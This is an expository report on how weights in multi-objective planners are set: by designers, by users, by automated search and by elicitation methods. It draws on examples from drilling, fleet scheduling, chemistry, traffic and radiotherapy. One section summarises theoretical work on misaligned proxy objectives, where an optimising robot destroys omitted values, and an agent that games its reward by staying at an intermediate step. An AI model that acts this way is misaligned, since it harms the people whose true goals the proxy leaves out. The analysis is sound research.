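The simulated well had two layers of oil-bearing sand. At first the objective function covered only the well's position and the cost of drilling, each with a weight of 1. Each stretch of well scored the thickness of its layer in metres, and double that if it ran through the most productive zone, just below the layer's roof. The upper layer was thicker, so the planner steered the well towards it.

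Alyaev and colleagues then supposed that measurements showed poor sand as the drill bit entered the upper layer. In their scenario, the experts cut the weight on position to 0.3 and gave a weight of 0.7 to sand quality, which the original objective function had ignored. Each stretch scored 7 for quality in the upper layer and 14 in the lower one. The planner recalculated and took the well down to the lower layer.

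The formulas show why it moved. If h is the thickness of a layer in metres, a stretch through that layer's best zone scores as follows, leaving out a drilling cost of less than 0.1:

Before the change, in either layer: 2h

After the change, in the upper layer: 0.3 × 2h + 0.7 × 7 = 0.6h + 4.9

After the change, in the lower layer: 0.3 × 2h + 0.7 × 14 = 0.6h + 9.8

Before the change, the thicker layer scored higher, however small the difference. Afterwards, the upper layer scored higher only if it was more than 8 metres thicker than the lower one. In the planner's starting models, the two layers averaged about 5 and 7 metres thick, so a difference that large was very unlikely.

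Adjusting the original two weights could not have produced this result, because neither position nor drilling cost favoured leaving a thicker layer for a thinner one further down. The experts needed a goal for sand quality, and somebody had to program it before they could weight it. The programmed quality scores mattered as much as the weight. If the lower layer had scored 8 instead of 14, the same weight of 0.7 would have outweighed a thickness difference of only about 1.2 metres.

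The correction came late, which made the well worse. The drill had already entered the upper layer, and it can turn by only 2 degrees between decisions. Alyaev and colleagues compared the result with wells that aimed for the lower layer from the start and concluded that choosing the right objective before drilling gives a better well. That supports the designers who want to settle the weights early, although in this scenario nobody knew about the poor sand early enough to do so.

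The example shows that the planner can respond to new weights, but it gives little evidence that users would choose good ones. Alyaev and colleagues invented the discovery "for the sake of argument" and picked the new weights themselves. They did not explain how real experts would arrive at 0.3 and 0.7. They also tested the planner with fixed weights on 100 simulated wells, but demonstrated reweighting on only one.

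### A theorem about omitted goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objective functions that leave something out. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy objective function that covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it can't increase it further.

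The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that for any level of true value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy eventually brings true value down to u or lower, however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that the guarantee fails if the sets aren't compact.

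The robot's proxy score rises whenever it moves resources from an omitted attribute to a counted one. Early trades may also benefit the person. But as the counted attributes grow, each further gain is typically worth less or takes more resources, while the robot still treats the omitted attributes as worthless.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy covers only those two. The table works through one case, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero and that revenue and engagement rise together while the other two fall together.

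| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system increases value at first, then reduces it below its starting level. Better weights on revenue and engagement wouldn't help, because any positive weights would still drive diversity and well-being to zero, and the final value could not exceed 14.1.

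In this case the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorem's conclusion that value can fall without limit holds only if an omitted attribute has no such floor nearby. Many planners score goals as fractions between 0 and 1, so a surveillance mission that leaves out tracking can lose at most all of the tracking. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises completely, whereas a short mission may end while the trades are still worthwhile.

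Wrong weights can do serious damage even when no goal is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a theoretical paper from 2025, constructs an example in which an agent's reward function is correct except that it also gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step, a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. The agent gets the most reward by staying at the intermediate step forever, because after reaching the goal it would have to wait a long time for another substantial reward.

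### What repeated updating restores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person see the state of the world at regular intervals and choose whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. A replacement can cover different attributes, so the person has more control than an operator who can only change the weights.

Updating alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on a counted one before the person can react. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the counted ones.

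The person can then choose attributes by their sensitivity, which measures how much true value an attribute adds for the resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of attribute i, U is true value and C is the function that limits resources. If the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and assigns them the same value as the person does, small improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to increase true value. The person chooses again at each interval as the sensitivities change.

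In the recommender example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes matter most. At the start, revenue and engagement have sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two attributes have sensitivities of about 0.07, so the original proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. Someone who checks often enough ends up with a utility of 20 instead of 14.1.

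However, the guarantee can stop holding before the process reaches the best point. If three attributes are at 4 and the fourth is at 7.2, true value is 19.2 and could still rise to 20. But three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, and a proxy that covers two of them might take resources from the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process reaches the best point if the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant. At each step, the person then gives the robot only the most and least sensitive attributes, so that it trades one for the other. They acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant would be difficult in practice.

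The theorem is a strong argument against leaving an incomplete objective function running, but a weaker one for letting users set weights. It assumes that the person always knows which attributes matter most and sees the true state of the world. In the recommender example, the person never has to change the proxy, only to stop the robot in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on misspecified objectives, accordingly lists the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system optimises.

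### When new weights make no difference

A user's control over the weights is worth little if the planner returns the same plan whatever weights the user sets. This will often happen when a planner chooses among a limited number of plans, because each plan that can score highest does so over a range of weights, as surveillance plan A does. The drilling planner probably behaves similarly. If the upper layer were 2 metres thicker than the lower one, and the weights on position and quality summed to 1, any quality weight above about 0.36 would favour the lower layer (ignoring the value lost while crossing the rock in between). Experts who set the quality weight to 0.4 would get the same layer as experts who set it to 0.9.

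There is little evidence on whether changing the weights changes what real planners produce, and it is mixed. The drilling planner switched layers after a large change that included a new goal. But when Wilde and colleagues varied the weights of their robot planner more finely, they found no new paths. Ji and colleagues reported that their flood planner still outperformed other methods when the weights changed slightly. Clare and colleagues counted how often operators changed the weights, but not how often the schedule changed as a result.

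Insensitivity to the weights does no harm when one plan is best under any reasonable weights, and a designer's rough guess would then have worked just as well. It becomes a problem when a user wants a different plan that exists and can't get it. A plan that stays the same through small weight changes can also change sharply with the next one, as when the surveillance planner jumps from A to C, which may surprise a user who has learned that the weights do little.

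### Misread controls and lost time

Users may also misunderstand what a weight does. In the system that Clare and colleagues tested, operators could only set each goal to high or low priority. High priority gave a goal a weight of 1, and low priority gave it 0.05, or 0 for destroying hostile targets. If the planner simply adds up the weighted scores, only the ratios between weights affect how it ranks schedules. Setting every goal except hostile destruction to high therefore produces the same ranking as setting them all to low, though an operator could easily believe that four high priorities demand more of the planner than none. The vehicles would still behave differently, because the fuel setting also changed their speed.

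The labels could also mislead operators. When an operator gave area coverage high priority, the vehicles searched on their own and ignored search tasks the operator had created, even though those tasks also covered ground. One participant who could set several priorities at once complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Clare and colleagues point out that participants had only a short training session and knew little about how the planner worked, but expect real operators to be in much the same position.

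A preview helps with both problems, because the user can see whether a change has any effect before accepting it. Alyaev and colleagues' planner lets the team try out weights at each decision and see the resulting paths. Recalculating the paths took about ten seconds on a workstation, which is quick enough for drilling. In Forest and colleagues' experiment with aircraft missions, each search took 20 to 30 seconds and the whole process took up to 15 minutes. That would be far too slow for an operator who has seconds to react. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that faster search methods suit fast-changing problems better but may produce worse plans.

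The time needed to set weights depends partly on the controls. Operators who could prioritise only one goal at a time changed the objective function an average of 28 times in a 20-minute mission, compared with 12 times for those who could prioritise several goals together. Neither group spent significantly more time on the planning screen than operators with fixed weights, so they seem to have made the changes during time they were already spending on the schedule.

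Slow adjustment also weakens the guarantee that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved. It holds only if the robot changes the world slowly between the person's interventions. If the recommender system can go from its best point to its worst in an hour, a person who reviews the objective once a day will change it too late, however well they choose the new one.

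## The case for letting a search procedure set the weights

In automated weight tuning, a computer chooses the weights instead of designers and operators. The computer tries thousands of settings, checks the plan each one produces and keeps the setting with the best results. This spares people from guessing at weights, but they still have to define what counts as a good result.

### One optimisation inside another

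Tuning puts one optimisation problem inside another. The planner solves the inner problem by finding the best plan for a given set of weights. The search solves the outer problem by changing the weights until the plans do well on another measure, M.

Inner problem: x*(w) = the plan x with the highest Σ wᵢvᵢ(x)

Outer problem: find the weights w with the highest M(x*(w))

M can include things the planner's formula leaves out. For instance, a surveillance team could run each plan through a simulator and count the hostile boats the plan stops.

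Suppose plan A stops three boats in ten and plan C stops six. The planner returns A at every coverage weight above 0.5 and C at every weight below it, so M stays at 0.3 as the weight falls from 1 to 0.5, then jumps to 0.6. Small changes from a starting weight of 0.8 leave M the same, so they give a search no indication of whether to raise or lower the weight. Tuning methods therefore often treat the planner as a black box, trying weights from across the whole range and recording the results.

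Tuning a weighted sum still can't produce plan B, even if B would do best on M.

A search can run separately for each mission, or once over many missions to approximate the best fixed weights. The second option gives a stricter baseline for judging human operators than a designer's first guess does. Operators who beat the guess may only have corrected it, but if they also beat the weights from a thorough search, they have done something fixed weights couldn't, at least on that measure.

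### Bayesian optimisation for a military fleet

Vescovi, Cestari and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management*, built a planner with the Italian Air Force that schedules each aircraft's monthly flight hours and inspections. It minimises a weighted sum of five terms. The goals are to keep the maintenance docks full, spread flying evenly, use up the remaining hours of aircraft that are close to an inspection, fly more in the early months, and meet each squadron's target for flight hours.

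According to Vescovi and colleagues, these goals affect one another so much that even experts struggle to weight them. The planners have simpler requirements for the result: no empty docks, and major inspections staggered so that no queue forms. In the test squadron of 20 aircraft, the one furthest from its major inspection should have the full 2,000 flight hours left, the aircraft ranked 11th should have 1,000, and each aircraft should be about 111 hours from the next.

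The outer measure combines these two wishes. Apart from a constant, it is

M = total gap from the ideal hours + 10,000 × months that docks stand empty

and lower is better. Vescovi and colleagues search for the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which works as follows:

1. The user sets limits on each weight. The program draws some sets of weights at random within those limits, runs the planner on each and computes M.
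2. It fits a statistical model to these results. For any set of weights, the model predicts M and gives a margin of uncertainty.
3. A formula called the acquisition function rates the untried weights, typically favouring those with a good predicted M or a large uncertainty. The program picks the set with the highest rating.
4. It runs the planner with that set, computes the real M and updates the model.
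5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The model reduces the number of planner runs needed. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five weights would take 100,000 runs, and the team's computer couldn't solve even one five-year plan all at once.

Vescovi and colleagues tested the tuning on a fleet that started in poor condition, with few flight hours left before inspections. They used a version of the planner in which three weights vary by aircraft, depending on how close it is to inspection and how far it is from its ideal hours. Each has a base value and a slope, so the search had six numbers to set. It raised the base weight on full docks from the team's manual setting of 0.4 to 0.92, and cut the one on even flying from 0.5 to 0.07. Over ten simulated years, the tuned planner left fewer docks empty and kept the fleet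 closer to its ideal hours.

This is weak evidence that automated tuning sets weights better than people do. The manual weights came from a single attempt at trial and error, the test covered one fleet, and the gains are shown only in graphs, without numbers. The comparison also used the same two measures that the search had optimised, so the tuned weights were likely to do better.

### Many sets of weights for one molecule

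A search can also look for several useful sets of weights instead of one best set. *From Feasible to Practical* (Hastedt, Zhang and del Rio Chanona, 2026) does this for retrosynthesis, the task of working backwards from a target molecule to chemicals a laboratory can buy. Its program, MORetro*, scores each route on sustainability, toxicity and how easily a factory could separate the products. A fourth goal, which doesn't count in the final results, guides the search towards chemicals for sale.

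MORetro* runs several searches at once, each with its own weights, on a shared tree of possible reactions. It keeps every route that no other known route beats, including compromises that no weighted sum would rank first. It periodically replaces the weights, using Bayesian optimisation to predict which new ones will most improve the set of routes it has kept.

The outer measure for the collection is hypervolume, the amount of space between the routes found and a fixed reference point. For the surveillance plans, which have two goals, this space is an area. Measured from (0, 0), plan A covers a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Adding C increases the covered area to 0.32, and adding B increases it to 0.41, whereas B does not improve the average over weights that Nguyen and colleagues used for their lists of plans.

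Hastedt and colleagues compared MORetro* with a single fixed set of weights on 190 molecules, using three models to predict reactions. They gave molecules without a route a hypervolume of zero. The last two columns of the table show the average hypervolume for only the molecules with a route, calculated by dividing the overall average by the share of molecules that had one.

| Reaction model | Route found, fixed | Route found, searched | Hypervolume, fixed | Hypervolume, searched | Solved only, fixed | Solved only, searched |
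|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Edits | 90.5% | 97.9% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| PDVN | 69.8% | 96.8% | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| NeuralSym | 47.4% | 60.0% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Much of MORetro*'s advantage seems to come from finding routes where the fixed weights found none. The fixed weights always gave 0.4 to the guiding goal, whereas MORetro* could raise that weight when a molecule proved difficult. The last two columns are not a fair comparison, because the molecules that the fixed weights solved were probably the easier ones. Other results suggest that the searched weights also found better routes. Between 18 and 36 percent of the fixed-weight routes were no better than some MORetro* route on any goal and worse on at least one. Only 2 percent of MORetro* routes were worse than a fixed-weight route in this sense.

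The fixed weights were not a strong baseline, though. Retro*, an older program that pursues a single goal, had a higher average hypervolume than the fixed weights with all three reaction models. MORetro*'s hypervolume was 5 to 8 percent higher than Retro*'s, but Retro* found routes for slightly more molecules. The Bayesian part may not have mattered much, since weights from an evenly spaced grid did about as well in several of the experiments. Hastedt and colleagues also tested only three final goals and only costs that add up reaction by reaction.

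MORetro* returns a set of routes, and a chemist who wants to make the molecule still has to choose one.

### Objective functions written by language models

Language models can write the objective function as well as its weights. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 read the code of simulated robot tasks and write reward functions for them. The system trained an agent on each reward, reported the results to the model and asked for improvements. Across 29 tasks, its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The human rewards came with the benchmark tasks, so their designers had not worked under the same conditions. The comparison used a separate measure of success for each task, which people had also written.

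*EvoSignal* (2026) applies the same loop of writing, testing and revising to complete programs for traffic lights. It starts from 11 programs and has language models revise them 200 times, testing each new version in a traffic simulator. The finished program runs without a language model. At each junction, it computes a priority for every group of traffic movements and gives the green light to the group with the highest priority.

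The outer score S covers average travel time, the number of queuing vehicles and waiting time:

S = w₁/(1 + travel time/100) + w₂/(1 + queue/100) + w₃/(1 + waiting time/50)

A higher score is better, and the researchers chose the weights. They ran one search with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another with 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, which gives waiting time almost no weight. The table shows the results for the winner of each search on the traffic that both searches used, with scores calculated with the formula.

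| Program | Travel time | Queue | Waiting time | S at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | S at 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the first search | 277.7 s | 163.3 | 34.3 s | **0.398** | 0.333 |
| Winner of the second search | 271.9 s | 155.5 | 42.0 s | 0.388 | **0.339** |

Each program scores higher than the other under the weights that produced it. If travel time and queues have equal weight, the two programs tie when waiting time has a weight of about 0.14. A city council would get one program if it set the waiting-time weight to 0.10 and the other if it set it to 0.20.

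Both programs perform well by ordinary standards. In five traffic scenarios, the first cut waiting time by 17 to 49 percent compared with the best of 12 existing controllers. But in the scenario used for the search, four of those controllers had shorter travel times than the first program. The second program beat all 12 on all three measures in that scenario.

The outer weights also had less predictable effects on other traffic. In one scenario from Hangzhou, the first program did better than the second on all three measures, including the two that the second search had favoured. Choosing the outer weights therefore doesn't guarantee the behaviour they favour in a new place. All these results come from simulation.

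### Radiotherapy planners and their weights

Radiotherapy is a good place to compare people with automated tuning, because planners there have long tuned weights by hand. They need to give a tumour its prescribed dose of radiation while sparing the organs around it. Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy*, use a typical objective function. In simplified form, the planner minimises

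L = Σ ω_target × (dose − prescribed dose)² + Σ ω_organ × (dose)²

with a separate weight ω for each target and organ. The software finds the beam intensities that give the lowest L.

Physicians judge plans by dose limits rather than by L. One such limit is a mean dose of at most 26 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) to each parotid gland, which produces saliva. A human planner therefore keeps adjusting the weights and rerunning the software until the doses meet the limits. Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Dose Manifold*, point out that the planner doesn't know beforehand which trade-offs a patient's anatomy allows, so when the search stops depends on the time available and the planner's experience.

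Madondo and colleagues automated the search with reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives the doses to the targets and organs and picks one of 22 changes to the weights. Its reward is the resulting change in a 150-point score that combines published criteria with the hospital's guidelines. The team trained a separate agent for each patient, using the original scan and simulated changes in the tumour, then tested it on that patient's later scan.

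One study tested two learning methods on eight patients. The plans started at an average of 120.8 points. A human planner's plans reached 136.3, and those of the agents trained with the two methods reached 139.6 and 141.5. But the agents had trained on the same score used to compare the plans, and the comparison included only eight patients and one human planner.

*Large-scale automatic carbon ion treatment planning for head and neck cancers* (2025) found a smaller difference with another reinforcement-learning system. The system's plans averaged 85.9 percent of the available points, compared with 85.0 percent for the manual plans, while scores varied by about 7 points from patient to patient. The automated plans were clearly better for five organs, including the spinal cord and both parotid glands, and comparable for the tumour and most other organs.

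*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* compared automated and manual plans for ten patients with head and neck cancer. (VMAT is radiotherapy in which the machine rotates around the patient while the beam is on.) Target coverage was similar. On average, the automated plans lowered the maximum dose by 5.1 Gy to the brainstem and 2.9 Gy to the spinal cord, and the mean dose by 4.8 Gy to the parotid gland on the tumour's side. The average reduction for the pharynx was 2.0 Gy, but the standard deviation was 7.1 Gy, so the automated plan must have given at least one of the ten patients a higher dose there.

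### What clinicians chose

A physician who compares two plans without knowing which is automated can object to things that a score leaves out. But most of these blind comparisons test software that predicts a suitable dose from past human plans and then finds machine settings that reproduce it. Such software takes its trade-offs from earlier planners instead of searching for new weights. These studies show whether plans get worse when nobody adjusts the weights by hand, but they provide little evidence on whether a search would choose better weights.

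The result most favourable to manual work comes from Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*. Physicians at Heidelberg University Hospital compared an automated and a conventional plan for each of 22 patients. They preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated plan for four, rated the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one. They judged 86 percent of the automated plans acceptable, compared with 95 percent of the conventional ones.

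Poor trade-offs explain only part of that preference. The automated system also outlined the prostate and nearby organs, and its target volumes were smaller, with a median of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68. Neugebauer and colleagues give this as the main reason for the physicians' choices, along with slightly weaker protection of the rectum. All three unacceptable automated plans had a target that overlapped an organ. The automated plans had better target coverage, which physicians rated good for all 22 patients, compared with 19 for the conventional plans. Preparation time fell from 87 minutes to 9.

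Automated plans did much better when people drew the outlines for both the automated and manual plans. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three physicians reviewed plans for 20 patients and preferred the automated plan in 45 of 60 reviews. They would have approved the automated plan for treatment in 58 reviews and the manual plan in 55. Blinding doesn't seem to remove the advantage. In *Semi‐automated hippocampal avoidance whole‐brain radiotherapy planning*, one oncologist scored both plans for 20 patients without knowing which was automated. The automated plans averaged 4.9 out of 5 and the manual plans 3.4, and four manual plans needed major revision.

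Relying on a single reviewer is a weakness in this evidence, because reviewers disagree and the result can depend on which one a study uses. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared the same 16 pairs of plans. The first preferred the automated plan in ten cases, and the second preferred it in six.

Comparisons can also mislead when they include more model plans than manual ones. *Knowledge-based planning for intensity-modulated proton therapy of the breast and chest wall* reports that a blinded physician preferred a model's plan for 11 of 20 patients. But the physician ranked two model plans against one manual plan for each patient, so random choices would have put a model plan first for about 13. When each model is compared separately with the manual plan, one ranked higher for 11 patients and the other for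 10, which is about what chance would produce.

Preferences can also change when real treatment depends on them. According to the review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, McIntosh and colleagues found that clinicians chose the machine's plan over the human one in 72 percent of comparisons, but that treating physicians chose it 21 percent less often once the system was in use. In a small study of throat cancer by van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in the *Proceedings to the 61st Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group*, reviewers who didn't know which plan was which also preferred the automated one less often for new patients (five of eight) than for past patients (all ten).

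In that study, a technologist could spend up to two hours improving each automated plan, including by changing the weights. The study therefore compared people who started from a machine's plan with people who started from scratch, and it can't show how much the adjustments added.

### Someone still has to choose the outer measure

Critics of automated tuning object that it only moves the human choice from the weights to the measure used to judge them. In the fleet planner's outer measure, for example, a dock standing empty for one month counts as much as all 25 aircraft being 400 hours off their ideal at the end of a year, because Vescovi and colleagues chose a factor of 10,000 to make the two parts comparable. They kept that factor the same in all their tests. An air force that worried more about queues than empty docks might want a factor of 1,000, and the search would probably return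 different weights.

The other systems contain similar choices. Someone decided how to divide Madondo's 150 points among the tumour and the organs. Even hypervolume depends on the reference point and on the range that the researchers use to normalise each cost. *An Iterative LLM Framework for SIBT utilizing RAG-based Adaptive Weight Optimization* (2025), a paper on planning radioactive seed implants, says that the difficulty of designing rewards has held back the use of reinforcement learning to tune weights. An agent that sets weights needs its own reward function, so its designers face the original problem again.

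Human choices can also enter through ordinary language. *RadOncGym* (2026) is a test environment in which language models propose weights for radiotherapy plans and decide when to run a full physics calculation instead of a quick estimate. Its instructions require the model to protect target coverage before seeking optional reductions in the dose to organs, so whoever wrote them set a priority between the tumour and the organs without giving either a numerical weight.

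Defenders of tuning can reply that an outcome is often easier to judge than a weight. A physician can explain why 26 Gy is a sensible limit for a parotid gland and check whether a plan meets it, but has no way of knowing whether that gland's weight in L should be 3 or 30. The right weight also depends on the patient's anatomy, while the limit can stay the same across patients. Vescovi and colleagues make a similar case for the fleet, where tuning replaces five obscure weights with two familiar aims and one number to balance them.

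This reply works best when people agree on what a good outcome looks like and can measure it. The two lung oncologists disagreed about which plans were better even though they were judging finished plans, not weights. A convenient measure also doesn't always track the outcome that matters. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues cite a study of systems that predict radiation doses, in which prediction accuracy correlated only moderately (0.5 to 0.62) with the quality of the resulting plans. A search that picked the most accurate system would not reliably have picked the one that produced the best plans.

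Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted goals also applies to the outer measure, M. A person adjusting weights by hand may notice that M omits a goal and stop, but an automated search will keep going as long as M improves.

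## Asking people for weights

Designers and operators who set a planner's weights directly have to say how much each goal counts. Somebody has to do the same for the outer measure in an automated search. All three approaches therefore depend on whether people can state weights that reflect what they want. Decision analysts have developed careful ways of asking, but experiments going back to the 1970s have found that the answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

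### Swing weighting

Suppose the surveillance planner has a third goal, saving fuel. The plans it could return cover 20 to 90 percent of the map, track 20 to 90 percent of known targets, and use 60 to 100 litres of fuel.

In swing weighting, an analyst asks the operator to imagine a plan with the worst level of every goal: 20 percent coverage, 20 percent tracking and 100 litres of fuel. The operator chooses the goal they would most like to raise from its worst level to its best. This improvement, called a swing, gets 100 points. The operator gives points to the other swings by comparison, and the analyst divides each goal's points sᵢ by the total:

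wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

An operator who gives 100 points to coverage, 60 to tracking and 40 to fuel gets weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

*Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) presents a framework for deciding which staff data a company should analyse. The framework uses swing weighting because the method needs few comparisons and people without technical training can follow it. Participants can do the exercise with cards on a large sheet of paper.

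The imagined plan can be hard to take seriously, though, because nobody would ever propose it. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on an invasive species, gives this as the reason for using a more general method. The analysts described a more natural reference state to an expert and asked for comparisons with states that differed from it in one respect. Each answer ruled out some weights, which left a range of acceptable weights instead of a single set. They ran the procedure twice with the expert and reported the second round.

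### Trade-offs, ratios and ranks

An analyst can also look for two plans that the operator finds equally good. Suppose both plans burn 100 litres. One has the best tracking and the worst coverage. The other has the worst tracking, and the analyst adjusts its coverage until the operator can't choose between them. If v is the value of that coverage level on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then

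w_tracking = v × w_coverage

Our operator would stop at 62 percent coverage, which is 0.6 of the way from 20 to 90. Asked a similar question about fuel, the operator would stop at 48 percent, or 0.4 of the way. Since the weights must add up to 1, they are again 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the operator says how many times more important each goal is than each other goal, usually in whole numbers from 1 to 9. Whole numbers can't express a ratio of 100 to 60, so suppose the operator rounds up:

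| | Coverage | Tracking | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Tracking** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Fuel** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

If A is this table, the weights w are the solution of

Aw = λw

where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue. (The equation finds weights whose ratios fit all the answers as a compromise.) Here the weights are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A compromise is necessary because the answers contradict each other slightly. If coverage is twice as important as tracking and tracking is twice as important as fuel, coverage should be four times as important as fuel, but the operator said three. Analysts measure such contradictions with the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of goals. It is zero for perfectly consistent answers and about 0.005 here.

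The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons. The operator names the most important goal, B, and the least important, W, and compares the others only with those two. With seven goals that takes 11 comparisons, against 21 for the AHP. One version then finds the weights that make ξ as small as possible while satisfying

|w_B − a_Bj × w_j| ≤ ξ and |w_j − a_jW × w_W| ≤ ξ for every goal j

where a_Bj is how many times more important B is than goal j, and a_jW is how many times more important goal j is than W. With the same answers as in the table, the weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17.

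The least demanding question is which goal comes first, second and third. Rank-order centroid weights turn a ranking into numbers by averaging all the weights that agree with it. The weight of the goal in place k is

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three goals this gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

| Method | What the operator says | Coverage | Tracking | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 100, 60 and 40 points | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
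| Trade-off questions | Equally good at 62% and 48% coverage | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| AHP | Ratios of 2, 3 and 2 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best-worst | Ratios of 2, 3 and 2 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Rank-order centroid | Coverage, tracking, fuel | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The operator's preferences are the same in every row, but the planner would give up as much as 28 percentage points of coverage to save 40 litres with the swing weights, and at most 13 with the rank-order weights.

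### When the range changes

Suppose the engineers find an engine setting that keeps every plan at or below 80 litres. Fuel use now runs from 80 to 60 litres, half the old range. If every litre saved is worth the same, the swing on fuel is worth 20 points instead of 40. The total falls to 180, and the weights should become 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

If the operator keeps the old weights, the planner will give up 1.4 percentage points of coverage, instead of 0.7, to save a litre. Rank-order weights can't reflect the change, because the ranking stays the same.

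People don't adjust their importance ratings enough when the alternatives change. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) ran two experiments in which people rated the importance of goals, and found them unwilling to change their ratings. The researchers suggested, charitably, that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance and see no reason to abandon it because an analyst has added or removed some options. If so, the ratings are meaningful, and the analyst only has to find out which range people had in mind.

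Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested this idea. Weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber also measured how much people adjusted their weights, using an index where 1 means they adjusted as much as the theory requires. Scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. An operator who made 34 percent of the required adjustment would cut the fuel swing from 40 points to about 33 instead of 20. The error was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated ratios directly.

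The wording of the question also matters. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, the range had no effect on their weights. With swing weighting and trade-off questions, the weights moved in the right direction, but less than they should have. Fischer's values on the index ran from 0.12 to 0.78.

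That is a good reason to state the worst and best levels whenever asking someone for a weight. The high and low priorities in Clare and colleagues' experiment were in effect direct ratings of importance, the method that did worst in Fischer's comparison.

### Splitting a goal into parts

The amount of detail used to describe an objective also affects the weight people give it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. The subjects were 256 business students in Aachen evaluating a future job, according to a table of such experiments in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). The students gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The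 effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole jobs.

Weber and colleagues suggested that spelling out a goal makes it more noticeable. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposed a mechanism that an analyst can correct for. They assume that people first divide the weight equally among the items they are shown, then adjust towards what they want but stop too early.

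To see how much this could matter in a simplified case, suppose the operator wants weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 but always stops halfway between equal weights and those. The table shows what happens if the designers split "tracking" into "tracking large boats" and "tracking small boats", and the operator cares equally about both.

| | Coverage | Tracking (total) | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator wants | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
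| Stated, three items on the list | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Stated, four items on the list | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Tracking overtakes coverage even though the operator's wishes haven't changed. Designers who write the list can therefore shift the weights without setting any of them, and may not notice.

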